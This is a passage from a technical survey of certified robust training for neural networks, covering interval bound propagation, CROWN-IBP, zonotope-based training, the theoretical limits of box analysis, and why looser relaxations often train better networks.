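where tᵢ ranges over [−1, 1] and belongs to that neuron alone. An affine layer multiplies the centres and the shared coefficients by W, as in a zonotope, and the private radii p by |W|, as in a box. The analysis can add the error from an unstable ReLU to pᵢ instead of creating a new shared term, so the number of shared terms does not grow. The disadvantage is that errors stored in p can no longer cancel in later layers. Without shared terms a hybrid zonotope is a box, and without private ones it is an ordinary zonotope. Mirman and colleagues offer several transformers that trade precision against speed.

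Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) write in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that DiffAI could train much larger networks than the semidefinite method. They list DiffAI's certified accuracy as 96.6% on MNIST at a radius of 0.1 and 52.2% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255.

### IBP training

Gowal and colleagues used only boxes, the loosest of these domains, and got better results than the more precise methods in most of their comparisons. They attribute this to three changes in how training uses boxes.

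In the simplest change, Gowal and colleagues merge the subtraction of two scores into the last affine layer before applying the box rule. This bounds each margin directly, as DeepPoly does, instead of subtracting the two scores' intervals, and it brought a small but consistent improvement.

They also mix the certified loss with the ordinary one:

κ × (loss at the unperturbed input) + (1 − κ) × (certified loss).

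The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to ½ during training, so the network first learns to classify and then to be verifiable.

The most important change is to raise the perturbation radius slowly during training, from 0, where the certified loss equals the ordinary loss, to the target. In the two-neuron example, the certified loss is 0.08 at a radius of 0, 0.12 at 0.1 and 1.70 at 1. At small radii the gradient still carries information about the classes, and the weights can adapt before the bounds become very loose. Gowal and colleagues found this schedule necessary. The final training radius is often larger than the radius used for testing. For example, they used a single MNIST network, trained at 0.4, for test radii of both 0.2 and 0.3.

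A box analysis takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, one epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training and two minutes with a faster version of Wong and Kolter's method that estimates some quantities by random projection. IBP's speed allowed Gowal and colleagues to train larger networks. Their largest for MNIST and CIFAR-10 had 230,000 hidden neurons and 17 million parameters, and they could not run Wong and Kolter's method on it.

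To measure certified accuracy, they used a mixed integer programming solver for up to ten minutes per image, followed by a linear programme if it ran out of time:

| Dataset and radius | Standard accuracy | Certified by boxes | Certified by the solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.9% | 97.1% | 97.8% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.3% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 70.2% | 44.1% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 49.5% | 31.6% | 32.0% |

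The previous best certified accuracy on MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3 was 80.7%. Training had changed the networks so much that, in three of the four rows, box analysis, the crudest method, could certify nearly as much as the solvers, which need the most computation.

The CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 needs correcting because the network was trained with an extra adversarial loss, which Zhang and colleagues learned from the IBP team. Without that loss, the certified accuracy was 27.1%.

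Gowal and colleagues also trained a network with 1.8 million hidden neurons on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes and a radius of 1/255. Boxes certified 6.1% of the images, a nontrivial result given that a constant classifier would reach 0.1%. However, standard accuracy was only 16.0%, compared with 51.2% for ordinary training and 48.5% for adversarial training.

A network trained with boxes may be hard to certify with other analyses. Zhang and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with IBP and certified it in three ways at a radius of 0.3. Certified accuracy was 89.3% with boxes, 34.7% with CROWN, and 2.2% with a version of Wong and Kolter's bound. On networks with ordinary training, CROWN and Wong and Kolter's bound are usually much tighter than boxes.

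### CROWN-IBP

IBP training can fail early on, because the bounds of an untrained network are extremely loose. Zhang and colleagues wanted tighter bounds for this phase without the cost of full linear bound propagation. Most of that cost comes from the hidden neurons, since CROWN runs a separate back-substitution for each of them. Their method, CROWN-IBP, saves this work in two steps:

1. A forward pass computes intervals for all hidden neurons with boxes.
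2. A single round of back-substitution, which uses those intervals to relax the unstable ReLUs, computes linear bounds for the margins alone.

For a network with L layers of n neurons, full CROWN takes about Ln times as long as an ordinary pass. The backward part of CROWN-IBP takes only about one pass per class, or about ten for CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues later removed this factor by bounding the loss directly instead of bounding each margin.

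In the two-neuron example, the box intervals of the hidden neurons are exact, so CROWN-IBP gives the same margin bound as CROWN, −0.5. This makes the certified loss 0.97 instead of 1.70. In deeper networks the box intervals are loose, which makes CROWN-IBP weaker than full CROWN.

The training loss uses a weighted average of the two margin bounds, with weight β on the CROWN-IBP bound and 1 − β on the box bound. An average of two valid lower bounds is also valid, so the proof of the certified loss still applies. In most experiments β falls from 1 to 0 while the radius grows, so training starts with the tighter bound and ends with pure IBP. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout because linear bounds work better at small radii.

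On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, CROWN-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 93.0% and a standard accuracy of 98.2%. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was 54.0% at 2/255 and 33.1% at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with IBP, using the same settings for the ordinary loss, and these reached 44.8% and 28.8%. The comparison at 2/255 somewhat favours CROWN-IBP, because they certified its networks with the tighter bound and the IBP networks with boxes.

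CROWN-IBP also made training more reliable. Across smaller architectures, IBP without the ordinary loss did not always converge when the perturbation radius grew quickly, while CROWN-IBP did better at every schedule length tested.

### Shorter schedules through better starting weights

One epoch of IBP or CROWN-IBP is fast, but the published CIFAR-10 networks needed 3,200 epochs, mostly because the radius had to grow slowly. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) traced this to two problems.

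One is that box bounds explode in an untrained network. If a neuron has n inputs whose intervals have average width d, its own interval has an average width of n·w·d, where w is the average absolute weight. Starting weights are symmetric around zero, so a ReLU then cuts off half of this width on average. From one layer to the next, the intervals therefore grow by a factor of

n·w/2.

For a layer with n inputs, standard methods choose starting weights whose size is proportional to 1/√n, because positive and negative contributions to an ordinary sum largely cancel. Box radii add up absolute values, so nothing cancels. With one widely used method, the radii grow by a factor of √n/4 in each layer, which is about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the average absolute weight 2/n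 and the growth factor exactly 1.

The other problem is that IBP training tends to produce dead neurons, because a ReLU that is inactive on the whole ball outputs exactly 0 and adds no width to later intervals. A neuron that is always off contributes nothing to the classification and passes no gradient back to earlier layers.

Shi and colleagues counter this by adding batch normalisation after every layer, which shifts and rescales each neuron's values to a stable mean and variance. This centres the intervals near zero, where fewer neurons are permanently off. While the radius grows, they also add two penalties to the loss. The first applies when a layer's average interval is much wider than the input intervals, and the second when active and inactive neurons contribute very unequally to a layer's mean and variance. Both penalties shrink to zero as the radius reaches its target.

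After 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, plain IBP certified 30.6% of test images. Full batch normalisation raised this to 33.0%. Adding only the new starting weights then lowered it slightly, to 32.4%, but adding them together with both penalties raised it to 34.4%. The best single run reached 35.0%, against 33.1% for CROWN-IBP after 3,200 epochs. Training took about 2.6 hours on one GPU, compared with an estimated 101 GPU-hours for the original CROWN-IBP. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, the best network reached 17.6% certified accuracy after 80 epochs.

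### Set-based training with zonotopes

Most later methods kept boxes, but some recent work trains with zonotopes. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, point out that DiffAI computes a whole zonotope of possible outputs and then uses it only to bound the worst case. Their loss also depends on the zonotope's size. For an output zonotope c + Ge, it is

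(1 − τ) × (cross-entropy at the centre c) + (τ/ε) × F.

Here F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of G, divided by the number of outputs, and τ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. Koller and colleagues use F because a zonotope's volume is hard to compute. The gradient of F with respect to G is proportional to G, so a gradient step shrinks every error term by the same proportion and pulls each possible output towards the centre. They call this a gradient set because each output in the zonotope has its own gradient, whereas the earlier methods use one gradient for the whole set.

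This loss can fall below the worst-case loss, whereas the certified loss is an upper bound on it. In the two-neuron example, the score of the rival class has the zonotope 1 + e₁ + ½e₃ + ½e₄. The cross-entropy at the centre is 0.20 and F is 0.61, so with τ = 0.1 the loss is 0.24, while the true worst-case loss is 0.47. A low value during training therefore does not prove that the network is robust, and a verifier has to check the finished network. F also penalises error terms that raise all scores equally, even though they do not change any margin.

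For a layer with n neurons and q error terms, the computation grows with n²q, roughly q times that of an ordinary pass. A fast zonotope analysis should then be able to verify the trained network without case splitting. Koller and colleagues report results competitive with other robust training methods. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies the approach to control. It uses zonotopes to simultaneously train and verify a network that represents a boundary a physical system cannot cross on its way to an unsafe state.

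### The price in standard accuracy

Certified training lowers standard accuracy by about a percentage point or less on MNIST, but by far more on CIFAR-10. The next table gives the published results of these methods, with the later version of Wong and Kolter's method that uses random projections. Newer methods have improved on all of these results.

| Training | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
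|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.3% | at most 12.8% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Dual loss, later version | 68.3% | 53.9% | 28.7% | 21.8% |
| DiffAI | 62.0% | 52.2% | 40.2% | 23.2% |
| IBP | 70.2% | 50.0% | 49.5% | 32.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.5% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 33.1% |
| IBP, short schedule | not reported | not reported | 48.9% | 35.0% |

The certified accuracies come from verifiers of different strengths, so differences of a point or two mean little. The loss of standard accuracy is much larger. At 8/255, each of these networks misclassifies at least half of the unperturbed test images.

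Robustness itself may require some loss of accuracy, but it does not explain a loss this large. Gowal and colleagues cite an adversarially trained network with 87.3% standard accuracy and 47.0% accuracy under a 20-step attack at 8/255. Their own IBP network had 49.5% standard accuracy and 39.9% accuracy under the same attack. The two networks have different architectures, and a stronger attack might lower the first one's score. Even so, the comparison suggests that much of the lost accuracy comes from making the network provable with loose bounds, as when training removed x₂ from the two-neuron example.

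Users can choose how much standard accuracy to give up for certified accuracy. With CROWN-IBP at 8/255, giving the ordinary loss half the weight in the final objective, instead of none, raised standard accuracy from 46.0% to 54.5% and lowered certified accuracy from 33.1% to 30.5%. Because of this tradeoff, Kaulen and colleagues argue that a single pair of accuracies is a poor way to compare methods. They automatically tuned several methods and often found settings that beat the published ones on both measures, so poor tuning caused part of the reported drop in accuracy.

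Zhang and colleagues conjecture that training on linear relaxations over-regularises the network, especially at large radii. They tracked the size of one layer's weights in a small MNIST network as the radius grew from 0 to 0.3. With CROWN-IBP the weights kept growing. With the later version of Wong and Kolter's method they did not grow, and from a radius of about 0.2 they shrank slightly while the certified error rose. Loose bounds cannot be the only cause of over-regularisation, since the dual loss uses tighter bounds than IBP and still gave the worst results at 8/255.

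## Which functions interval analysis can certify

Box bounds are loose on ordinary networks, but certified training can produce networks with tighter bounds, at some loss of accuracy. The loss may be unavoidable because no accurate network has tight box bounds, or there may be accurate networks with tight bounds that training doesn't find. The tightness of the bounds on a given network is little evidence either way, because two networks can compute the same function and have very different bounds.

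Take the function that equals 1 for x ≤ 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays at 0 from there on. Both of these networks compute it:

- Network A: 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)
- Network B: ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

For x in [0, 2], the true range is [0, 1]. In network A, the two ReLUs lie in [0, 2] and [0, 1]. Box analysis does not account for the fact that they rise together, so it returns [−1, 2]. In network B, the inner ReLU lies in [0, 2], so 1 minus its output lies in [−1, 1]. The outer ReLU cuts off the negative part, leaving exactly [0, 1]. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) makes the same point with another pair of networks for this function.

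Clipping a network's outputs to their true range on one region makes the box bounds exact there, but not on other regions. In the two-neuron example, capping the rival's score at 2 gives the exact range [0, 2] at radius 1. At radius 0.5, the box bounds are still [0, 2], but the true range is [0, 1]. A classifier has to be verifiable around many inputs, so it matters whether one network can have tight bounds on every box.

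### A universal approximation theorem for boxes

The classical universal approximation theorem states that neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a compact (closed and bounded) set as closely as one likes. Baader and colleagues proved a version for box analysis. For every continuous function f on a compact set and every δ > 0, there is a ReLU network n such that

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n♯(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ] for every box B in the set,

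where l and u are the minimum and maximum of f on B, and n♯(B) is the interval that the box analysis returns. If B is a single point, this is the classical theorem. The interval n♯(B) always contains every output of n on B, but it may miss some values of f, which n only approximates.

Suppose a classifier with continuous scores is robust on the balls around a finite set of images. Its smallest margin over those balls is then positive. If δ is smaller than that margin, the theorem provides a network that gives the same answers and that box analysis can prove robust on every ball. In the two-neuron example, the smallest margin is 0.5, so δ = 0.4 gives a network with a box lower bound of at least 0.1.

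The proof constructs the network explicitly:

1. Cut the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2.
2. Lay a grid over the inputs, fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 between neighbouring grid points.
3. For each slice, find the grid rectangles on which f lies above the slice. For each rectangle, build a "bump", a small network that outputs 1 on the rectangle and falls to 0 before the next grid points.
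4. Add up each slice's bumps and clip the sum at 1.
5. Multiply each clipped sum by δ/2, add the results, and add the minimum of f.

If f lies well above a slice on a box B, one of that slice's rectangles contains all of B, so its bump returns exactly [1, 1], and clipping removes whatever the other bumps add. If f lies well below the slice on B, every bump returns exactly 0. If f crosses the slice within B, [0, 1] is the correct output. Errors can arise only in the two slices nearest each end of the range of f on B, so each bound is off by at most δ.

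Baader and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = −x³ + 3x on [−2, 2], using five slices of height 0.8. On the box [−1, 1], the true range is [−2, 2] and the analysis returns [−2, 1.2]. The upper end is 0.8 too low, which is within the allowed δ of 1.6.

These networks are far too large to build for images. A grid with ten cells per side has 55 possible intervals in each coordinate, so there are up to 55ᵐ rectangles for m inputs. That is 3,025 for two inputs and about 10⁵³⁴⁶ for a CIFAR-10 image. Baader and colleagues use the construction only to prove that such networks exist and do not give a training method.

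### Other activations, and the difficulty of finding the network

Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended the theorem to activation functions they call squashable, meaning that one can use them to build a non-decreasing function that levels off at different heights on the left and right. Sigmoid and tanh already have this shape. ReLU qualifies because ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)), the mirror image of network B, rises from 0 to 1 and stays there. Compressing such a function far enough horizontally makes it nearly a step, and steps can mark out the rectangles. For ReLU networks, this reduces the size of a bump from 10m − 3 neurons to 4m + 2, but the number of bumps still grows exponentially with m.

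Wang and colleagues also proved that no fast general method can find these networks, unless P = NP. For a network with inputs and outputs between 0 and 1, estimating the lowest and highest outputs to within δ is NP-hard for any δ below ½. If δ is at least ½, the task is trivial because [½, ½] is always an acceptable answer. The proof turns a logical formula into a network whose maximum output is above ½ + δ if some assignment satisfies the formula, and at most ½ − δ if none does.

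A fast procedure for converting any network into one with nearly exact box bounds would solve this task, because a single box analysis of the new network would give the answer. The result concerns the worst case over all networks, so it leaves open whether training can find suitable networks for a particular dataset.

### Three points that boxes cannot fully certify

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved a result that seems to contradict the universal theorem. Their example requires the output to be positive around the point 0 on a line and negative around −2 and 2, at every radius below 1. A small ReLU network meets this requirement by computing 1 − |x|, but box analysis cannot prove, for any ReLU network, that the requirement holds at all of these radii.

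By continuity, any network that meets the requirement must output 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues show that if a ReLU network gives the same output at two points, then box analysis of some interval strictly between them gives bounds that include that output. Here, that means there is an interval [a, b], with −1 < a ≤ b < 1, whose box bounds include 0. Some ball around 0 with radius below 1 contains [a, b]. Enlarging the input box never tightens the output bounds, so the bounds for that ball also include 0 and the proof fails there.

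A family of small networks shows how this fits with the universal theorem. For a cutoff c from 0 up to, but not including, 1, let

g(x) = 1 − (ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(−x − c))/(1 − c).

This function is 1 between −c and c, falls to 0 at ±1, and is negative beyond those points. With c = 0 it is 1 − |x|. On [−r, r] with r ≥ c, each ReLU ranges over [0, r − c], so the box lower bound is 1 − 2(r − c)/(1 − c). This bound is positive when r is below (1 + c)/2. The bounds around −2 and 2 are exact because only one ReLU is active there.

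Interval analysis therefore proves all three points robust up to radius 0.5 with c = 0, and up to 0.9 with c = 0.8. For each fixed radius below 1, it can certify some network, but it cannot certify any single network for all of these radii. The weight 1/(1 − c) grows without limit as the radius approaches 1. With a fixed radius, the output can change sign in the gaps between the balls and so stay a positive distance from 0 on the balls, but the gaps close if one network must work for every radius below 1.

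Mirman and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation for the low accuracy of certifiably robust networks. That claim seems too strong, because the standard benchmarks fix one radius, and at a fixed radius the universal theorem covers any finite dataset that some continuous classifier separates robustly.

Their other theorem does apply at a fixed radius, but only to networks with one hidden layer. It concerns points spaced 2 apart, with labels that alternate between −1 and 1, and networks that output exactly the label at each point. For a radius α of at most 1, boxes cannot prove any such network robust once there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. That is 9 points at a radius of 0.5 and 25 at 0.1. Networks with one hidden layer can still classify any number of these points robustly.

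This is difficult because the output has to switch between rising and falling at every point. Each switch needs a ReLU, which stays active for every input on one side of that point. The slopes of the active ReLUs largely cancel in the actual output, but box analysis adds their absolute values, so the bounds get looser towards the ends of the row. Deeper networks can clip these contributions, as the bumps in the universal construction do.

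The three-point argument relies on continuity, which computer arithmetic lacks. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that compute with floating-point numbers, the rounded numbers computers use. It proves that for any target function, continuous or not, some network matches the rounded target exactly on inputs between −1 and 1, and interval analysis of that network returns the exact minimum and maximum on every box. So a scaled-down version of the three-point problem has a solution, in which the output jumps between two neighbouring floating-point inputs. The theorem holds even if the activation function is the identity, since rounding already makes addition and multiplication non-linear.

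### Exact bounds on every box

The universal theorem for real numbers allows an error of δ. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) asked which continuous piecewise linear functions, the kind that ReLU networks compute, can be represented by a network whose analysis is exact on every box.

For functions of one input, the answers are:

| Analysis | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All piecewise linear functions |
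|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly with a fixed lower slope of 0 or 1 | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle relaxation | yes | yes | open |
| Joint relaxation of a whole layer | yes | yes | yes |

Interval analysis can bound an increasing function exactly because the function is a sum of ramps, each of which rises once and then stays flat. Two nested ReLUs compute a ramp with exact bounds, much like network B. Every ramp is lowest at the left end of an interval and highest at the right end, so adding their ranges gives the exact range of the sum. Interval analysis cannot do this for |x|. The function equals 1 at both −1 and 1, so by the result of Mirman and colleagues, the bounds for some interval strictly between −1 and 1 include 1, even though |x| is less than 1 there.

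The triangle relaxation is exact for |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On [−1, 1], its upper bounds for the two ReLU terms are ½(x + 1) and ½(1 − x), which add up to 1. Interval analysis gives an upper bound of 2.

A tighter analysis also gives exact bounds for more of the networks that compute the same function. A network can compute a convex function with n linear pieces by summing a linear term and one ReLU for each of the n − 1 bends, and each ReLU can open to the left or to the right. The triangle relaxation gives exact bounds for all 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations. Among networks that sum such ReLUs without a linear term, DeepPoly with its slope fixed at 0 gives exact bounds for exactly one.

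With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation fails on a very simple function. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network computes max(x, y) with exact triangle bounds on every box, and the same then holds for every looser single-neuron relaxation. The proof has three steps:

1. A finite ReLU network bends along finitely many lines. Somewhere on the diagonal x = y there is therefore a small square in which every ReLU either is stable or switches exactly on the diagonal.
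2. Within that square, one can collapse the network to a linear function plus a multiple of ReLU(x − y) without loosening its triangle bounds.
3. The only network of this form that computes the maximum is y + ReLU(x − y). On a square with sides of length s, its upper bound is too high by s/2.

The failure is surprising because the exact range is easy to compute: the maximum is lowest at the lower-left corner of the box and highest at the upper-right. The theorem guarantees an error only on some square, which may be tiny. The universal theorem also holds for the triangle relaxation, because it is at least as tight as interval analysis, so some network approximates the maximum with bounds within δ on every box. Joint relaxations can bound the maximum exactly, but the universal convex barrier of Mao and colleagues still limits them on other networks.

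### Box bounds over unlimited context

Recurrent networks read a sequence one token at a time and carry a fixed-size state from each step to the next. Box analysis of these networks takes a constant amount of computation per token, but small errors may build up over a long sequence. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that whether they build up depends on how the layer updates its state.

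Mamba, minGRU and some other recent architectures update each state variable h separately by h ← ah + u, where a is between 0 and 1 and both a and u are computed from nearby tokens. Given the intervals for a and u at each step, the box analysis returns the exact range of h after any number of steps. If a is fixed and u has radius ρ, the radius of h approaches ρ/(1 − a) and never exceeds it. For a = 0.9 and ρ = 0.01, the limit is 0.1.

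Boxes can diverge when the update rotates the state. Xie and Alanwar give an example with two state variables:

h₁ ← 0.6(h₁ + h₂) + x/2 and h₂ ← 0.6(h₂ − h₁) + x/2, with x in [−ε, ε].

Apart from the effect of the input x, each step rotates the state by 45 degrees and multiplies its length by about 0.85, so the true state stays within 4.7ε of zero. Interval analysis has to enclose each rotated box in a larger box aligned with the axes, so the box radius grows to 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1) after t steps, or about 23,000ε after 50. Discs avoid this growth because rotation doesn't change their shape. On two trained models with rotating states, the box bounds overflowed the computer's number range on almost every document after 1,024 tokens of context, while disc bounds stayed usable at any length.

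In the older LSTM and GRU cells, the factors depend on the previous state, and box bounds can be finite but still useless. Xie and Alanwar construct an LSTM whose reachable states shrink to a point as ε goes to 0. Its outputs can only range from −1 to 1, yet for every positive ε its box settles at a width of at least 0.94. In trained cells, box bounds could not certify anything when the perturbed token was 128 or more steps before the end.

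Even in the favourable case, an analysis that is exact over time can still be loose overall, because the intervals for a and u may be loose. On ordinarily trained models with such updates, box analysis lost between 508 and 178,000 times as much margin as the gradient predicts for tiny perturbations. That ratio barely changed as the context grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens.

Xie and Alanwar use these updates to certify a document that follows any number of copies of a passage, with each copy perturbed separately. One certificate covers every finite number of copies and the infinite limit, and the computation required does not depend on the number of copies. On ordinarily trained models, the method certified at most 0.5% of documents, even for perturbations as small as 10⁻⁸.

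Standard certified training does not reliably fix this, because it computes its bounds on finite texts. In Mamba and minGRU, the added term shrinks in proportion to 1 − a, so training can reduce these bounds by moving a towards 1, even though the radius keeps growing on longer texts. For example, a variable with a = 0.9999 and an eventual radius of 1 has a radius of only 0.05 after 512 tokens. When Xie and Alanwar put the unlimited-context bound into the loss and capped how slowly variables could change, minGRU-type models reached 83.7% standard accuracy on film reviews, and 72.2% of documents were certified against synonym substitutions for every number of copies. These models had only two layers, and they retained no detectable trace of a document after another 4,096 tokens.

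## Why looser relaxations often train better networks

Looser relaxations often train better networks, which is surprising because a tighter relaxation proves more about a given network. If relaxation A proves every property that relaxation B proves, then the weights with the highest certified accuracy under B have at least as high a certified accuracy under A. The best weights for A are therefore at least as good as the best weights for B.

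In practice, training with boxes, the loosest relaxation in common use, has usually given higher certified accuracy than training with zonotopes or linear bounds. Researchers call this the paradox of certified training. The proof concerns the best possible weights, and gradient descent may have more trouble finding good weights when the bounds are tight.

### Five relaxations compared

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same networks with five relaxations. One was the simplest kind of hybrid zonotope, which puts a box around each unstable ReLU and treats everything else exactly. Another was the CROWN-IBP bound, which they used throughout training instead of gradually replacing it with box bounds.

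To compare tightness, they took an ordinarily trained MNIST network, plotted the share of images that each relaxation certified against the radius, and computed the area under the curve. A larger area means a tighter relaxation. The other columns show certified accuracy after training:

| Training bound | Tightness | MNIST, convolutional, 0.3 | MNIST, fully connected, 0.3 | MNIST, fully connected, 0.1 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
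|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.73 | 86.8% | 74.0% | 89.5% | 29.0% |
| Hybrid zonotopes | 1.76 | 83.7% | 57.0% | 88.4% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP bound | 2.15 | 75.4% | 70.5% | 90.6% | 24.3% |
| Zonotopes (DeepZ) | 3.00 | 69.8% | 64.2% | 92.5% | 22.8% |
| Linear bounds (CROWN) | 3.36 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 91.6% | out of memory |

At the large radii, training with boxes gave the best results on all three networks. On the convolutional MNIST network, boxes beat zonotopes and linear bounds by about 17 points. The choice of verifier doesn't explain this gap. Each network in the table was certified with the relaxation used to train it, but certifying the zonotope-trained convolutional network with CROWN instead raised its result only from 69.8% to 74.0%.

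At a radius of 0.1, however, the three tightest relaxations all beat boxes on the fully connected network. Jovanović and colleagues note that the paradox rarely appears at such small radii and focus on large ones.

### Bounds that jump

Gradient descent relies on small changes in the network's weights having small, predictable effects on the training bound. Several of the tighter relaxations are discontinuous, meaning their bounds can jump as the weights vary.

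Jovanović and colleagues demonstrate the problem on a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and one trainable number w. Its output is ReLU(x + w) + 1. For any w between −1 and 1, the lowest output is 1, and boxes find exactly that. CROWN replaces the ReLU with a lower line of slope 0 or 1, whichever gives the smaller triangle:

- If w ≤ 0, it uses slope 0, and the lower bound on the output is 1.
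- If w > 0, it uses slope 1, and the lower bound is (−1 + w) + 1 = w.

As w rises past 0, the bound drops from 1 to 0. At w = 0.1, the gradient points towards larger w, although lowering w by 0.1 would raise the bound from 0.1 to 1.

Hybrid zonotope bounds jump when a neuron changes between stable and unstable. Suppose x lies in [−1, 1], two neurons both compute ReLU(x + w), and the output is their difference, which is always 0. When w is 1 or more, both neurons are active, the analysis cancels them, and the bound is exactly 0. When w is just below 1, both are unstable, so the analysis puts each one in its own box, [0, 1 + w], and the lower bound falls to nearly −2. Plain boxes never use the cancellation, so their lower bound is about −2 on both sides of w = 1, with no jump.

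DeepZ's zonotopes also change without jumps. Their slope u/(u − l) approaches 1 as a neuron becomes active and 0 as it becomes inactive, matching the slopes for stable neurons. Jovanović and colleagues prove that the bounds from boxes and from DeepZ are continuous in the weights of every ReLU network.

### Bounds that bend

A continuous bound can still be hard to optimise. In the one-neuron network above, DeepZ uses the slope (1 + w)/2, and its lower bound on the output is (1 + w²)/2. This bound equals 1 at w = −1 and w = 1 but falls to 0.5 at w = 0, while the true minimum stays at 1. The bound is curved because the slope depends on w and multiplies another quantity that depends on w.

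Such products accumulate in deeper networks. If we shift the first layer's weights by δ in the direction of the gradient, each output bound is a piecewise ratio of two polynomials in δ. Jovanović and colleagues define a relaxation's sensitivity as the highest degree these polynomials can reach. Boxes and hybrid zonotopes have a sensitivity of 1, so their bounds are piecewise linear. For DeepZ and CROWN on a network with three ReLU layers and M neurons per layer, the researchers' formula gives 18M³, or 18 million when M is 100. This is only an upper limit, and most of the terms may be negligible, but functions of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

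The box relaxation is the only one of the five that is both continuous and insensitive. This combination may explain the results at large radii, but five relaxations are too few to rule out explanations based on other properties unique to boxes.

Jovanović and colleagues tested the effect of continuity more directly. They widened every interval in a box analysis by a fixed amount before each ReLU. In a second version, the widening varied between zero and that amount in a sawtooth pattern, which made the bound tighter but caused it to jump as the weights changed. With a maximum widening of 1, the continuous version reached 80.0% certified accuracy on the convolutional MNIST network. The sawtooth version reached 81.8% with widely spaced teeth, 79.9% with 100 times as many, and 57.0% with 1,000 times as many. Jumps can therefore greatly reduce certified accuracy even when the bounds are tighter,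 though in this test they did so only when they were very frequent.

No attempt to repair the tight relaxations made them train better networks than boxes do. Fixing CROWN's lower slope at 1, for example, removes the switch between slopes but creates a new jump where a neuron goes from unstable to inactive. Other repairs made the bounds much looser.

Some theory also supports training with boxes. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang et al., 2022) proves that gradient descent on box bounds reduces the robust training error of a two-layer ReLU network to zero with high probability. The proof requires a very wide network and a small enough radius, so it doesn't cover the large radii where boxes do best.

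### What box training does to a network

Easy optimisation would be of little use if box bounds stayed as loose as they are on ordinary networks. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measured how far training removes the looseness. Their measure, propagation tightness, is

τ = (radius of the smallest box around the true outputs) / (radius of the box that layer-by-layer analysis returns).

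The ratio τ lies between 0 and 1, and the box analysis is exact when τ is 1. For a two-layer linear network, the numerator of τ comes from |W₂W₁| and the denominator from |W₂||W₁|, so τ is lower when the boxes miss more cancellation.

The two-neuron example with the adjustable weight s illustrates this. Where both ReLUs are active, the network computes (x₁ + s·x₂) + (x₁ − s·x₂) = 2x₁. For a small radius ε, the true output radius is 2ε and the box radius is 2(1 + s)ε, so the tightness is τ = 1/(1 + s). Lowering s from 1 to 0 raises τ from 0.5 to 1 and removes x₂ from the first layer.

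For ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues compute τ at a given input for radii so small that no ReLU changes sign and the network is linear. On a small MNIST network, this estimate was within 2.2% of the exact ratio even at a radius of 0.1.

**Exactness restricts the signs.** A two-layer linear network has τ = 1 for every output only if, for each pair of an input and an output, all paths through the hidden layer change the output in the same direction. If no weights are zero, this condition fixes most of the signs of the inputs' effects on the outputs. For example, if raising input 1 raises outputs A and B, and raising input 2 raises output A, then raising input 2 must also raise output B. With d inputs and d outputs, one can freely choose only 2d − 1 of the d² signs, or 19 out of 100 when d is 10. This leaves little freedom for a classifier that needs one feature to count for one class and against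 another.

**Box bounds are far from exact on random networks.** With d hidden neurons and random starting weights, the true radius grows like √d, while the box radius grows like d because it doesn't account for cancellation. The ratio of the expected true radius to the expected box radius is therefore about √(π/(2d)), or 0.056 for 500 neurons, and it shrinks exponentially with depth. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change this ratio, so the starting weights of Shi and colleagues, which stop the boxes from growing, don't make the boxes more accurate relative to the true range.

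**Box training raises the ratio.** Mao and colleagues prove this for linear networks under some technical conditions and observe it in ReLU networks. As they raised the training radius on CIFAR-10 from 0.00001 to 0.05, the tightness of a small box-trained network rose to 0.98. Adversarial training barely changed it. The next table compares four-layer networks. COLT combines attacks with tighter relaxations and uses no box bounds, and its accuracies come from the original publication.

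| Training | Radius | Tightness | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| Boxes | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
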